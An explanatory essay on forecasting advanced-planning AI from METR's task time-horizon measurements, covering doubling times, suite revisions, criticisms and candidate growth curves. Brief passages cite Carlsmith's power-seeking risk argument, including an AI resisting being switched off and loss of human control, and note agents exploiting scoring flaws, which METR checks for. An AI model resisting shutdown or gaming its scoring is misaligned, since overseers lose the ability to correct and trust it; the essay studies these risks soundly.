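# From AI task-horizon trends to dated probabilities for advanced-planning systems

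## What is being forecast, and from what measurement

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it run commands, write files, look at the results and try again. Since March 2025, METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, has measured the ability of such agents by their *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2, a leading model of 2019, and many hours for the best models of 2026. It has doubled at a fairly steady pace, so the points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and forecasters extend that line to predict future horizons.

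Forecasters use the growth in agents' task length to estimate, for example, how likely it is that an *advanced-planning system* will exist by the end of 2028. Here, that means an AI system that can make and carry out long, many-step plans in the world at least as well as skilled people. The estimate is a *dated probability*, the chance that a stated kind of system exists by a stated date. Other people can score, argue with and plan around a forecast such as "40% by the end of 2028". They can never show that "AI will one day run long projects" is wrong, because it gives no date.

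### Why the date matters

Much of the interest in these forecasts comes from arguments about risk. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sets out six premises that lead from the feasibility of certain AI systems to a permanent loss of human control, all by 2070. The first premise, to which Carlsmith assigned a 65% probability, is that "It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems."

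APS stands for advanced, planning and strategically aware. *Advanced capability* means that the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or business strategy, hacking and persuasion. Many smaller systems working together can count as one system. *Agentic planning* means that the system makes and carries out plans toward objectives, using a model of the world to predict what its actions would lead to. Carlsmith's example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. A text generator that writes a good business plan on request qualifies only if it writes the plan to advance an objective. *Strategic awareness* means that the system's model of the world covers the effects of gaining or keeping power. Such a system could work out, about as well as a person, what would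 happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plans in Carlsmith's sense but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the game of Go.

APS systems and advanced-planning systems are similar, but their definitions differ too much for a forecast of one to serve as a forecast of the other. Carlsmith's definition of an APS system requires matching the best humans and being aware of power, but sets no minimum length for plans. An advanced-planning system only has to match skilled people, and plan length is central to its definition. Carlsmith's premise also concerns whether people could build an APS system at a bearable cost. Whether anyone has strong incentives to build one is a separate premise, which he puts at 80%. The probability that such a system exists by a given date should therefore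 be no higher than the probability that it is feasible by then.

Carlsmith's 65% was a personal judgment, made in 2021, when there were no time-horizon measurements. He drew on Open Philanthropy's investigations, including a model by Ajeya Cotra that estimated a probability above 65% for "transformative" AI by 2070, and on a survey of experts whose answers varied widely with the wording of the question. He could imagine a somewhat lower number, though anything under 10% seemed oddly confident to him. He also invited readers with other forecasts to substitute their own number, which could come from task horizons.

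Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5% for catastrophe by 2070 (in May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%). Raising only the feasibility premise from 65% to 95% gives about 7%, but an earlier date for the systems also changes the other premises' probabilities. Carlsmith gave 40% to the premise that safe APS systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy, and he remarked there that fifty years is a long time to make progress. If the systems arrive in 2028, most of that time is gone. He also argued that fast growth in capabilities leaves the world less time to see failures and correct them.

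Carlsmith held that the main arguments do not depend on any particular date. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers should expect to live to see whether he was right. He also noted that timelines affect how much today's systems reveal about later dangers. A nearer date presumably makes today's systems better evidence about those dangers.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The procedure comes from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The procedure starts with a *task suite*, a fixed set of tasks that both people and agents attempt. METR has had three versions of the suite: TH1 (March 2025), TH1.1 (January 2026) and TH2 (November 2026). METR's most recent results, also from November 2026, are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

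TH1 had 170 tasks, nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files was a shell script. One nine-minute task was to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster by writing custom code for a graphics chip.

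METR then times paid professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, as they do the tasks. They get bonuses for finishing and for finishing fast. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long, whereas an ordinary average would be five. For tasks without usable timings, METR uses expert estimates. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the share of such tasks in TH1.1 at 29%.

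The people METR times are new to the problem, so a "four-hour task" can take much less time for somebody who knows the project. On some repair jobs from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

Next the agents attempt the same tasks, several times each, and a program marks every run as a success or a failure. Where a task yields a score on a scale, METR sets the pass mark at human performance. Every agent now has a record of passes and fails on tasks of known length, and METR fits a curve to it:

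p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted probability that the agent completes the task, t is the length of the task in human time, and h is the agent's horizon. β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. The fitting procedure finds the h and β that best match each agent's record. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p = σ(0) = 1/2, so h is the *50% horizon*.

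Suppose an invented agent has a horizon of two hours and β = 0.6, with logarithms to base 2 so that one unit is one doubling. A 30-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the agent's chance of success is σ(1.2), or 77%. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer, so the chance is σ(−1.2), or 23%. The same curve gives the *80% horizon*, the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time. Since σ(1.39) is 0.8, and 1.39 divided by 0.6 is 2.3, the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings shorter than two hours, or about 24 minutes. This fivefold gap is normal, as Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

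Extending the invented curve to a 99% success rate gives a horizon of 36 seconds, which is not a credible estimate. In a 2026 METR piece on the method's limits, Thomas Kwa estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks in every length band, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. METR's suites fall far short of that.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organization posts its measurements, "half the time" means something between being able to do half of all two-hour tasks and having even odds on each of them. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

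The formula assumes that every doubling of task length makes a task harder for the agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, dropped this assumption and refitted the TH1.1 data. They found that difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller achievement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The longest tasks in the data took about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no a priori reason for the linear relationship to hold beyond that.

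METR computes each agent's horizon without using dates, and only afterwards plots it against the model's release date. METR found the steady growth in the data, and the formula would have allowed a different pattern just as well.

### Two misreadings

Kwa describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labor that an AI can replace at a 50% success rate. The hours measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, not how long the agent can work on its own, as people often assume. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people, partly because they write code in one go and look fewer things up. An agent may finish an eight-hour task in a few hours, while running all weekend without success adds nothing to its horizon.

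The word "serial" rules out the other mistake, adding up short tasks to get a long one. A thousand one-hour math problems would keep one person busy for a thousand hours, but METR counts them as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A thousand people, or a thousand copies of an agent, could divide them up and finish in an hour. Searching a ten-million-word text for a few stray facts can be split up in the same way. METR wants tasks that are harder to divide, and its model example is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

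This correction matters more than the other for a forecast about planning, because the horizon is relevant to planning only because later steps depend on earlier ones. If METR counted bulk work as long work, a system could reach any horizon with enough compute.

### From a horizon to a date

A forecaster who wants a date picks a *threshold horizon*, the horizon that seems sufficient for the capability in question. The *doubling time* is the calendar time in which the best models' horizon doubles. The *crossing date*, when the best models first reach the threshold, then follows from one line of arithmetic:

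crossing date = today + (number of doublings needed × doubling time)

The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the threshold to the current horizon. This example uses February 2026 as the formula's "today" and a threshold of 167 hours, the month of working time used by Kwa and colleagues. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model on METR's measure, at about 12 hours. The ratio is therefore about 14, which is 3.8 doublings. At seven months per doubling, the rough pace in the original paper, the horizon would cross the threshold in 27 months, in spring 2028.

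By this calculation, the trend appears to reach the threshold months before the end of 2028. That date depends on four inputs: the starting level, the doubling time, the shape of the curve and the threshold. Changing them one at a time gives very different dates.

| Change to the example | Doublings needed | Months from February 2026 | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 27 | spring 2028 |
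| Starting level 5.3 hours | 5.0 | 35 | around January 2029 |
| Starting level 66 hours | 1.3 | 9 | late 2026 |
| Doubling time 3 months | 3.8 | 11 | early 2027 |
| Doubling time 12 months | 3.8 | 46 | late 2029 |
| Each doubling 10% quicker than the last | 3.8 | 23 | early 2028 |
| Threshold of one working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 52 | mid-2030 |

The two alternative starting levels are the ends of the 95% interval that Cotra reports for the 12-hour figure. The interval is wide because Opus 4.6 had nearly exhausted the suite, which held few very long tasks. The difference between the two ends alone moves the crossing date by more than two years, from before the end of 2028 to after it. METR has since measured stronger models, so a forecaster in December 2026 starts from a higher level, but those models were also hard to measure because they were near the top of the suite. In May 2026 METR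 warned that TH1.1 gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

An error in the starting level shifts the forecast date by only one doubling time for each factor of two. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the post that introduced the method, illustrates this with a tenfold error. That is 3.3 doublings, which shifts the arrival date by about two years if each doubling takes seven months, or just over one year if each takes four.

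The starting level and the doubling time are also separate quantities, so one can be much more uncertain than the other. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in the human timings through to the final results. A systematic error as large as the spread between one person and another changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor shifts the trend line on the chart without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out the possibility that METR introduced one by having stronger people attempt the harder tasks.

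The table's doubling times of 3 and 12 months come from METR's early judgment that the horizon doubles between one and four times a year.

The formula as written assumes an *exponential trend*, in which every doubling takes equally long. In a *superexponential* trend, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The choice between these curves matters more for more distant thresholds. The invented 10% speed-up brings the one-month crossing forward by less than four months, but it brings the crossing of one working year forward by fourteen months, from mid-2030 to spring 2029. Neither curve allows for a *trend break*, which is a lasting change of pace or a sudden jump with no sign in the past data.

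The arithmetic gives a single date, but a dated probability requires a range of possible dates. In outline, the forecaster puts a range on each input and calculates what share of the resulting crossing dates fall before the end of 2028. That share is only the probability that a measurement on METR's scale passes a chosen threshold by then.

Whether the mark is the right one is a matter of judgment, and more measurements of the same kind would not settle it. Kwa, who helped to invent the scale, is wary of reading much into horizons of months or years. Month-long human projects mostly involve other people, but every task in the suite he was describing is self-contained, with no back-and-forth with a human. A three-year horizon could therefore mean that the AI could take a person's place on a three-year project, with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job alone.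 On his account, neither is the right answer.

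## Benchmark measurements of the doubling time

METR's data yield a doubling time, though they cannot show which horizon is long enough for advanced planning. METR has estimated the doubling time with each version of its task suite, and the figure has dropped from about seven months in March 2025 to under four in November 2026. Some of that drop is a real speed-up, because it also appears when later models are tested on the original tasks. The rest comes from changes to the tasks and from the choice of which years to include.

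### METR's three suites

METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date, using only models that set a record when they came out. In March 2025, the fit on TH1 gave a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days.

The interval comes from a *bootstrap*. A program randomly draws task families (groups of similar tasks) from the suite, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within those families, then draws from the attempts at those tasks, and recalculates the doubling time. After many rounds, the spread of the results shows how much the doubling time might have differed if METR had written different tasks of the same kind. The interval does not cover errors that every round repeats, such as an overestimate of how long a task takes humans.

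METR measured more models on TH1 over the rest of 2025, and the estimated doubling time for the whole period since 2019 fell to 196 days (162 to 223).

In January 2026 METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1, which added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and brought the total to 228. It also revised another 53, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could pass without doing the work. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them, so the other 26 lengths are estimates.

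METR re-measured 14 of its 33 models on the new suite. It could not easily rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so for the full period it combined their TH1 horizons with the new ones. The doubling time since 2019 was again 196 days. Growth over shorter periods was faster under TH1.1 than under TH1, with a doubling time of 131 days instead of 165 since 2023, and 89 days instead of 109 since 2024.

| Suite and period | Days per doubling (95% interval) | Growth per year |
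|---|---|---|
| TH1, 2019 to early 2025 | 212 (171–249) | 3.3 times |
| TH1, 2019 to late 2025 | 196 (162–223) | 3.6 times |
| TH1, since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 4.6 times |
| TH1, since 2024 | 109 | 10 times |
| TH1.1, since 2023 | 131 (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| TH1.1, since 2024 | 89 | 17 times |
| TH2, November 2026 | about 110 (3.6 months) | 10 times |

The new tasks changed the slope because they lowered the measured horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. On TH1, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had one of 289 minutes, a rise of 5.7 doublings. On TH1.1, their horizons were 3.5 and 320 minutes, a rise of 6.5 doublings. Over the 32 months between the two releases, the average doubling time was therefore 5.6 months on TH1 and 4.9 months on TH1.1.

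METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which can happen when there is no strict rule for choosing tasks. It considers TH1.1 the better suite. The new figure of 131 days falls inside TH1's interval, but METR points out that this is weak reassurance because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and TH1.1 kept 155 of the old ones.

METR changed its test software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, an open-source framework built by the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the two effects, it ran five models on the old tasks under both programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0, but only three tasks showed a statistically significant difference. Most of the change in the estimates therefore came from the new tasks rather than the software.

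Kinniment and colleagues published the TH2 results on November 20, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that take people far longer than any in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks, including some research tasks that require judgment and that models still do poorly on. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

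Both news reports give the earlier pace as a doubling every four months, which makes the change look tiny. That is close to the TH1.1 figure for the period since 2023, but METR's original estimate was seven months.

The TH2 doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between TH1.1's figures of 89 and 131 days. The recent pace has therefore roughly held, with no clear sign of a further speed-up and without the slowdown some people expected. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after TH1.1 came out, predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) took up a sizable share of compute spending.

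### Where the trend line starts

TH1.1 gives a doubling time of 196 days if the trend line starts in 2019 and 89 days if it starts in 2024. For a forecaster, the choice of start year matters more than any of the published intervals. The earlier example, from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a working month, needed 3.8 doublings. The crossing date is January 2027 if each doubling takes 89 days, June 2027 if it takes 131, and early 2028 if it takes 196.

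The doubling time differs between the periods because the horizons of OpenAI's models barely rose for more than a year and then climbed steeply. On METR's TH1.1, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, the November 2023 version had one of 3.6 minutes, and GPT-4o, from May 2024, reached five or six minutes. A trend line that starts in 2023 includes this flat stretch, while one that starts in 2024 leaves most of it out.

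Estimates for single years are noisier still. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025 so far, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Those figures make 2024 only slightly faster than earlier years, whereas METR's original paper had noted a possible speed-up that year to one doubling every three to five months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, that estimate rested on six data points. TH1.1 has only 11 record-setting models, so one unusually strong or weak release can change the slope over a year or two.

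The fast pace since 2024 is also partly due to measuring progress by task length. Between 2024 and early 2025, the best models' time horizons passed through the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks barely get harder as they get longer. An increase from 4 to 15 minutes counts as nearly two doublings, but in their refitted data it corresponded to little change in a model's chance of success on tasks of any length.

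A rough check is to measure growth only after the models had passed that stretch. Claude Sonnet 3.7, from February 2025, had a TH1.1 horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. That is 2.4 doublings at 3.7 months each, which is slower than the 89-day doubling time but much faster than the original paper's seven months, and nearly matches the TH2 result. The easily gained minutes seem to explain some of the speed since 2024, but far from all of it.

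Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also tried leaving human time out of the final scale. Their method, *item-response theory*, comes from educational testing, where it estimates pupils' ability and questions' difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. For AI models, it gives ability scores with no unit. Once rescaled, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the horizons that Nguyen and Fithian had corrected for the flat stretch did. METR's straight line may therefore track general ability at software tasks more closely than it tracks minutes of human work. This supports the steady trend as a description of progress, but it is less reassuring for anyone who needs the axis to show literal hours, such as a forecaster whose threshold is one working month.

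### Why the slope is steadier than the levels

METR could be wrong by a factor of two about how long a task Opus 4.6 can handle and still have the doubling time nearly right. One reason is that all the models attempt the same tasks, so an error in the human completion times that scales every horizon equally doesn't change the doubling time.

The length of the record also makes the estimated doubling time less sensitive to an error in a single model's horizon. Horizons grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in early 2019 to about five hours for Opus 4.5, which is 13.1 doublings in 81 months, or one every 6.2 months. If the last horizon is wrong by a factor of two and the first is right, there were 12.1 or 14.1 doublings, and each took 6.7 or 5.7 months. This large error in one model's horizon therefore changes the doubling time by about 8%.

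The human times contain errors of that size. In March 2026, METR published a note on its modeling assumptions that compared how long different people took on the same task. About 80% of individual attempts came within a factor of three of the task's estimated true length. For tasks with both an expert's estimate and real timings, about 80% of the estimates came within a factor of four.

When ErnestScribbler allowed for this uncertainty in November 2026, the intervals around the horizons widened by 14%, though the doubling time hardly moved.

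The same reanalysis, by ErnestScribbler, also accounted for failed human attempts. METR averages only the successful attempts, so a contractor who works for ten hours and gives up has no effect on the task's measured length. The people who succeed are probably faster or better suited to the task, so it looks shorter than it would for the whole group. Accounting for failures raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Even if the correction were 28% for the weakest model and 47% for the strongest, the difference would add only a fifth of a doubling to the growth over the whole record.

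METR usually reports an AI's horizon at a fixed success rate of 50% or 80%, whatever the length of the task. In a related criticism, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead compares AIs with the human success rates that METR has recorded for each task. If skilled people often fail at a long task, an agent that succeeds half the time may already be close to them. This matters a lot for the choice of threshold, because the definition of an advanced-planning system refers to skilled people and sets no fixed success rate. It matters less for how fast the 50% horizon is growing.

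Errors cancel only when they affect old and new models about equally. Many of the doubts about TH1.1 concern only the newest models, because it had few tasks hard enough to measure them.

### The ceiling of the task suite

To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. TH1.1 had no tasks longer than about 30 hours and few longer than eight. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours in the data, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. With so few failures on long tasks, the data hardly limit how high the horizon could be, so the interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, extends much further above the 12-hour estimate than below it.

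METR had expanded the suite a month earlier to deal with this problem. On TH1, the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times the central estimate, and the additional long tasks in TH1.1 cut that to 2.3 times. The estimate for Opus 4.6, which came out after the expansion, was more uncertain than Opus 4.5's had been on TH1.

Such an interval makes a doubling time measured over a short period almost meaningless. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 followed 2.5 months later. Taken at face value, the rise to 12 hours means a doubling every two months. But there was almost no growth if the true figure was 5.3 hours, and a doubling about every three weeks if it was 66. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. She also notes that agents had by then written a web browser and a C compiler, well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months,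 and had done better than a naive reading of their horizons would suggest.

In May 2026, when METR warned about values above 16 hours, it also added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the last model on the TH1.1 chart. Several strong models from that spring, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had no published horizon when METR listed the gaps. METR warns readers against treating its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. If METR skips a model that would have set a record, the chart shows the record being broken later than it was.

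The ceiling can distort the slope in two ways. A model that passes nearly everything gets a horizon that depends mainly on the shape of the curve, so the horizon could be too high or too low. If METR leaves out models whose horizons it cannot estimate, the line ends early and reflects older progress. TH2's longer tasks were meant to fix this, but Kinniment and colleagues still describe the capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their post.

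### How statistical settings move the result

The March 2026 note followed a mistake in METR's fitting procedure, which penalized steep curves enough to flatten every model's curve a little. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. When METR corrected the mistake on March 3, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, and those of earlier models changed less.

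The published doubling times of 131 and 89 days date from January, before the correction, so both are probably slightly too short. A 20% cut removes a third of a doubling, or about 5% of the doublings between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

The note then reports results under other reasonable assumptions, mostly for Opus 4.6, because that model is nearest the ceiling and its result depends most on the assumptions.

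| Setting | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes count as successes | 9 hours |
| One curve steepness shared by all models | a little over 8 hours |
| Correction for noise in the task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Counterintuitively, counting a model's occasional failures on very short tasks as successes lowers its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on these tasks, so each failure counts heavily against a steep curve and makes the fitted curve flatter. A flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%, and TH1.1 had no very long tasks to pull it down sooner. Without the failures, the curve can fall as steeply as the longer tasks suggest. The 80% horizon almost doubles,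 to more than two hours.

Fitting every model's curve with the same steepness is the strongest candidate to replace the standard method. METR tested each method by hiding a family of tasks, fitting the curves to the other tasks and predicting the results on the hidden ones. The shared steepness gave the best predictions. Nguyen and Fithian ran their own tests and also found that it beat METR's separate curves on nearly every measure.

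The noise correction instead addresses errors in the estimated task lengths. The tasks listed as longest are disproportionately ones whose lengths were overestimated, so a strong model's success on them inflates its horizon. To estimate the size of this effect, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This is a long extrapolation, and METR could not rule out any reduction in the horizons between zero and 60%. Models before Opus 4.5 were hardly affected.

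All these results stay within the original interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the lowest is right at the edge. The note describes the choice of tasks as a larger source of uncertainty than any of the statistical settings. Running an agent more often on the same tasks does little to reduce that uncertainty, because an agent tends to be either able or unable to do a given task. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts in the TH1.1 data were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.

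Even the lowest figure in the table has a limited effect on the longer trend. The horizon grew from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.6 months. If Opus 4.6's horizon is instead 5 hours 20 minutes and GPT-4's is unchanged, there were 6.5 doublings, or one every 5.4 months. Cutting the newest horizon by more than half therefore lengthens the doubling time by less than a month. But the adjustments mostly lower the newest horizons, so they suggest a somewhat slower recent trend than the published one.

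### The critics' case

Critics have published objections to METR's chart since 2025, mostly on Substack, LessWrong and the EA Forum. Nguyen and Fithian cite several of these critics, including Nathan Witkin and the forum writer shash42. Many of the objections concern whether the tasks represent real work and whether human time means the same thing from one task to the next. A suite of unrepresentative tasks could still show a steady doubling time, so the objections that cast more doubt on the slope are that the lengths of the long tasks are unreliable and that AI companies can train toward the test.

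The first criticism is largely true of TH1.1. Only five of its 31 longest tasks have measured human times, so the task lengths at the top of the chart are mostly estimates by researchers and outside experts. METR admits this. As one of its replies, it recalculated the horizons with every task longer than eight hours counted as exactly eight hours. Recent models' horizons fell by only 10% to 15%, and some were still above eight hours. If wildly exaggerated task lengths had been producing the high values, the cap should have reduced them by much more.

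The second charge is the subject of shash42's *How to game the METR plot* (2025). METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private, but the five tasks of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, are all public. Opus 4.6 did far better on them than Opus 4.5, which had come out less than three months earlier. On one, training a small chatbot, the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. On another, setting up a language model to solve competition programming problems in Rust, it rose from 25% to 100%. These five tasks are the main reason Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40% when METR counts only private tasks.

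When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks. METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized them. The model is also strong on other optimization problems of the same type, so METR treats the scores as legitimate and sees the episode mainly as showing how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by only 5% to 10%.

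METR also checks for cheating by the agents. Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which an agent may have exploited a flaw in the scoring, and several people review those runs before METR publishes a result.

These replies mostly address the accusation that companies trained on the test questions. A company could also train on thousands of tasks that resemble METR's, and keeping the test tasks private doesn't prevent that. The company might do this without trying to game the benchmark, because checkable programming problems are useful for training anyway. If each generation of models gets more of this practice than the last, the horizon on METR's tasks will grow faster than the general ability to do long tasks. Checks within METR's own suite can't establish whether this is happening.

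### Measurements on other tasks

In their original paper, Kwa and colleagues made one outside comparison, with SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software repair jobs. The doubling time there was under three months, much shorter than on TH1. However, the job lengths were annotators' estimates. If those were too low for the easy jobs, the weaker models' horizons would come out too short and the trend too steep, so the result is better evidence that horizons grow exponentially than of how fast they grow.

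*WeirdML Time Horizons* gives a doubling time closer to METR's. On WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, the best models' horizon doubled every 4.8 months between June 2023 and February 2026 (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8 months). Paying people to solve the problems would have cost too much, so language models predicted from detailed task descriptions how long a median AI researcher without AI help would need to reach various scores. The doubling time is wrong if those predictions are worse for hard problems than for easy ones, though it is unaffected if they are all too high by the same factor.

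METR's interval for roughly the same period is 107 to 161 days, or about 3.5 to 5.3 months, which agrees well with the WeirdML result. TH2's 3.6 months is just below the WeirdML interval. A forecaster who wants a single figure for the recent pace can reasonably use four months, with a range of three to six. The agreement is also evidence against the idea that METR's choice of tasks created the trend, although both benchmarks consist of technical problems with checkable answers, so any bias from training on that kind of work would affect both.

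The horizon lengths themselves differ between the benchmarks. WeirdML puts GPT-4 at about 24 minutes, while METR puts it at about 3.5 minutes. For GPT-5, *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives 14.5 hours and TH1.1 gives 3.6 hours. For Opus 4.6, they give about 38 hours and 12 hours. The same model can thus have a horizon three to seven times as long on one set of technical tasks as on another. At four months per doubling, a threefold difference in the starting level moves a crossing date by about six months, and a sevenfold difference by about eleven.

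## Which curve fits the trend

A doubling time of about four months is enough to forecast the next few doublings. For a threshold of a working year or more, the forecast also depends on whether later doublings will take four months too. Forecasters have fitted several curves to METR's data that are similar over the past but imply different lengths for later doublings.

### Four candidate curves

In these formulas, H is the horizon, H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and T is the time the first doubling takes.

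An exponential trend has a constant doubling time:

H = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

Going from a working month to a working year is 3.6 doublings, so it takes as long as going from one minute to twelve.

A two-speed exponential has one doubling time up to some date c and a shorter one, T₂, afterwards. If H_c is the horizon at date c, then from that date on:

H = H_c × 2^((t − c)/T₂)

A two-part exponential is a straight line with one bend on a logarithmic chart. Forecasters usually place the bend in 2023 or 2024. Because the doubling time is shorter after the bend, this curve reaches distant thresholds proportionally sooner than a single straight line does.

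In a superexponential trend the doublings keep getting quicker. One version cuts each doubling time by a fixed fraction, a:

H = H₀ × (1 − a × t/T)^(−k), where k = −ln 2 / ln(1 − a)

The bracket reaches zero after T/a months, when the horizon becomes infinite. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time, the doublings last 5, 4.5, 4.05 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 50 months. With a cut of 50%, k equals 1 and the formula becomes a simple hyperbola, H = A/(t* − t), where A is a constant and t* is the date of infinity. On curves that reach infinity on a set date, the horizon passes a thousand years only shortly after it passes ten years. Other superexponential curves keep steepening but never reach infinity, such as the double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon itself grows exponentially.

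A *logistic* curve levels off:

H = L / (1 + e^(−r × (t − m)))

L is the ceiling, and r sets how fast the horizon rises toward it. The date m is the inflection point, when the horizon is half the ceiling and growing fastest in hours per month. The curve never reaches a threshold above L.

In this illustration, all four curves start at the first GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and pass through Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026. The two-speed line doubles every seven months until it bends in September 2024. The superexponential uses a 10% cut, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 100 hours.

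| Curve | May 2024 | Feb 2025 | Nov 2025 | Dec 2026 | Dec 2027 | Passes a working month | Passes a working year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 30 min | 1.9 hours | 7.6 hours | 55 hours | 340 hours | mid-2027 | late 2028 |
| Two-speed | 14 min | 1 hour | 6.4 hours | 97 hours | 1,180 hours | early 2027 | early 2028 |
| Superexponential | 18 min | 1.2 hours | 6.2 hours | 218 hours | about 140 working years | November 2026 | May 2027 |
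| Logistic | 31 min | 2.1 hours | 7.9 hours | 39 hours | 81 hours | never | never |
| METR's measurement (TH1.1) | 5–6 min | 1 hour | 5.3 hours | | | | |

Up to November 2025, the curves never differ by much more than a factor of two, and they all miss GPT-4o, released in May 2024, by more than that. By December 2027, the highest curve is more than three thousand times the lowest, and in mid-2028 the superexponential curve reaches infinity.

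News reports of METR's November 2026 results put recent models' task horizons at about a work week. That is close to the logistic and exponential values for December 2026 and far below the superexponential one. This is only weak evidence against a curve this steep, because METR had changed its task suite by then.

### METR's comparison

METR's original paper compared three curves, using 11 record-setting models from 2019 to early 2025. The exponential fitted very well, accounting for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, depending on the details. A straight line in hours and a hyperbola both fitted poorly. The hyperbola failed because each of its doublings takes half as long as the last, and METR's record contains about a dozen doublings without anything like that acceleration. So the comparison rules out a very sharp superexponential but not milder ones.

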